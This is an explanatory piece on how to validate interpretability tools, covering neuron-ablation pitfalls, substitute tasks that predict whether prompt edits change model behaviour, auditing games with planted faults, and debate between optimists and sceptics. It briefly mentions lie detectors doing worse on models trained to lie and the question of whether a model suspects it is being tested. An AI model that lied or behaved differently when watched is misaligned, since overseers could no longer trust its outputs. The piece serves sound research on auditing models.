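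Planted properties aren't always easier to find than natural ones. Cooney's lie detectors did worse on models trained to lie than on models that lied because of a prompt. Whether planted faults are easier or harder to find, a tool's success rate on them may not match its rate on faults that developed on their own. This limits how far developers can rely on models with planted faults as the 59 unsound models needed to validate a very strong internal test.

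### Predicting what an intervention will do

Changing part of a model and watching its answer change can mislead, even though it seems like direct evidence. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small model which of two cities was a country's capital and looked for the neurons that mattered most. Setting 12 of them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded questions and for new countries. A researcher could naturally have concluded that these neurons contained the model's knowledge of capitals.

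If the neurons held information about a particular country, giving them the values they had on a question about a different country should have disrupted the answer, as setting them to zero did. It made almost no difference. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so setting them to zero had removed something the model always needed. Yavuz found no sign that this was information about any particular country.

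Yavuz then used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the first step ("France") made three models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each do this alone. A researcher who found one group might wrongly think it was necessary.

An intervention is useful when competing explanations predict different results for it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them could represent "doctor" or "male". Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor would show which, but more sentences about male doctors would not, because both explanations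 predict that the neuron will be active.

Stating the expected result in advance also makes it harder to explain away a failure. A specific prediction is best, because general damage to a model can change its answer in many ways. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model switched to a symptom of the other diagnosis it had been representing, which random damage would be unlikely to cause. But two algorithms passed every intervention test in the XOR network, so passing such tests doesn't rule out an alternative nobody has thought of.

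### Would this change your answer?

Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They chose a substitute task, one that has known answers and resembles the cases where people want to use the tools. The task was to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Researchers can find the right answer by making the change and running the model again.

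For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B answered that a function in a short computer program would return values from 2 to 9 when called with the numbers 10 and 2. The correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6 looked for surprising behaviour like this in responses to 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations, and ran experiments to find the causes. The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. After removing claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or affected by several changes at once, they had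 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A second AI model then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, first from the text alone and again with up to five uses of one of three tools: an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation; or a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features. The table shows how well each predictor separated true claims from false ones, measured by AUROC.

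| Predictor | Text only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The results were similar for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers allowed more uses of each tool. The test could have missed an improvement of about 0.01, but not a large one. The researchers had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

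The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but not the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel, but the user hadn't named one. It chose "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default setting would make no difference. The predictor had been closer to the right answer before it saw the descriptions. Without the experiment, there would have been little reason to doubt the descriptions.

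Karvonen and colleagues' study excluded interpretability methods that change a model's activations, because these come close to running the experiment itself. The results therefore provide little evidence about Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation, which predicted errors well on several tasks. It is also unclear how much the text-only predictions could have been improved.

Training on known results did help. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, its AUROC on new claims was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. But when they trained Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen therefore gained no measurable advantage from access to its own internal state. Both models seem to have improved by learning from thousands of experiments with known results.

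Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool for this task, since anyone with access to the model can run the experiment. They argue that substitute tasks are still the best available way to test tools for explaining behaviour. A tool that does well on questions with known answers may deserve more trust on similar questions without them, and failing on the known ones is a bad sign for the harder ones. Their main caveat is that a substitute task is useful only to the extent that it overlaps with the real use. Editing a prompt can reveal which words influenced an answer, but users may want to know something that no edit can isolate, such as whether the model suspected it was being tested.

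### Optimists and sceptics

In an April 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's faults. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, and worried that models might become extremely powerful before anyone understood them. His concern is a good reason to develop the tools, but it doesn't show that they already work. Doctors trust scans partly because they have compared them with what surgeons and pathologists found. The nearest equivalent for AI models is to test the tools on planted faults and substitute tasks.

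Lee and colleagues are optimistic about what interpretability could become, and they set out what it would have to achieve. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and after small changes. It is predictive if it correctly describes in advance how the model will behave in new conditions. They rate four families of methods as follows:

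| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models predict from concepts that experts chose, while attention maps show which words or image regions a model gives weight to. The ratings are judgments, and some are debatable. For example, many sparse autoencoder features do recur across random seeds, and a probe that researchers can reproduce may still fail to transfer to new questions.

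Interpretability has had practical successes. Lee and colleagues describe a concept bottleneck model that assessed arthritis from knee X-rays and became much more accurate when experts corrected the concepts it had identified. In another project, researchers stopped a model from writing code with regular expressions, a notation for searching text, by suppressing the related features. In both projects, people could check the results directly.

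Sceptics can point to disappointing results from the laboratories that build the tools. Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks. One came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Karvonen and colleagues add a negative result from Anthropic that also covers newer tools.

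A common reply is that the tools are for suggesting explanations, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the tool's output, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool may therefore have added little beyond what a well-informed guess would provide. Four cases are too few to settle this, and Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's is a possible counterexample, because it pointed to fragment length when the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

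The optimists and sceptics disagree more about how quickly interpretability tools will improve than about what the tools can do today. Neither side has shown that output that makes sense is enough reason to trust a tool on a question whose answer can't be checked.

### From a substitute task to a forecast

Suppose 90% of the tools that would work on real cases pass an easier substitute task, and 40% of the tools that wouldn't work also pass it. A pass then multiplies the odds that a tool works by 2.25, while a failure divides them by six. Someone who began with even odds would be 69% confident after a pass and 14% after a failure. These figures are invented, but a failure will be more informative than a pass whenever the substitute is easy enough for many bad tools to pass it. The auditing games show that tools can pass a substitute without working on real cases, since the same kinds of tools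 succeeded in the games and then gave no benefit on natural behaviour.

A user can also calculate how much doubts about a tool reduce the value of its findings. In the earlier forecasting example, 80% of sound models and 40% of unsound ones passed an internal test, so a pass was worth about 32 outcomes. Suppose the tool behind the test works on only half of models, and on the rest, 60% pass whether they are sound or not. Then 70% of sound models and 50% of unsound ones pass overall, and a pass is worth about 16 outcomes. If the tool works on only a quarter of models, a pass is worth about eight. A substitute task can help to estimate the share of models on which the tool works, but the user has to assume that the share is similar for the model and questions at hand.

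Some findings don't need this assumption, because a claim about a model can be easy to check even when the model's forecast isn't. If a tool's output suggests that a trade forecast for 2031 depends on one news article, the user can test this today by removing the article and running the model again, as Sarfati and colleagues did. Neither this test nor a perfect score on every task like the one Karvonen and colleagues used would show whether the article was right about the trade talks.

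To learn about the forecast itself, researchers would need a substitute that includes outcomes. They could examine models from 2023, write down which forecasts should fail if the relationships behind them broke down, and compare these predictions with what happened by 2026. If the predictions were better than those of someone who had read only the models' answers, that would be evidence that inspecting a mechanism helps to anticipate real-world failures, but only for the kinds of change that occurred in those three years.

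For medical claims, researchers could simulate two sets of patient records, one in which a heart drug saves lives and another in which the drug does nothing but doctors give it mainly to healthier patients. They could then train a model on each set and test whether a tool reveals which model has learned a real effect. They would know the right answer because they wrote the simulation. A tool that passed could help to catch models trained on real records that mistake patients' better health for an effect of the drug, provided that those records include the signs of health that influenced the doctors. If doctors chose patients partly by how well they looked, and nobody recorded that, the tool could not detect its influence.
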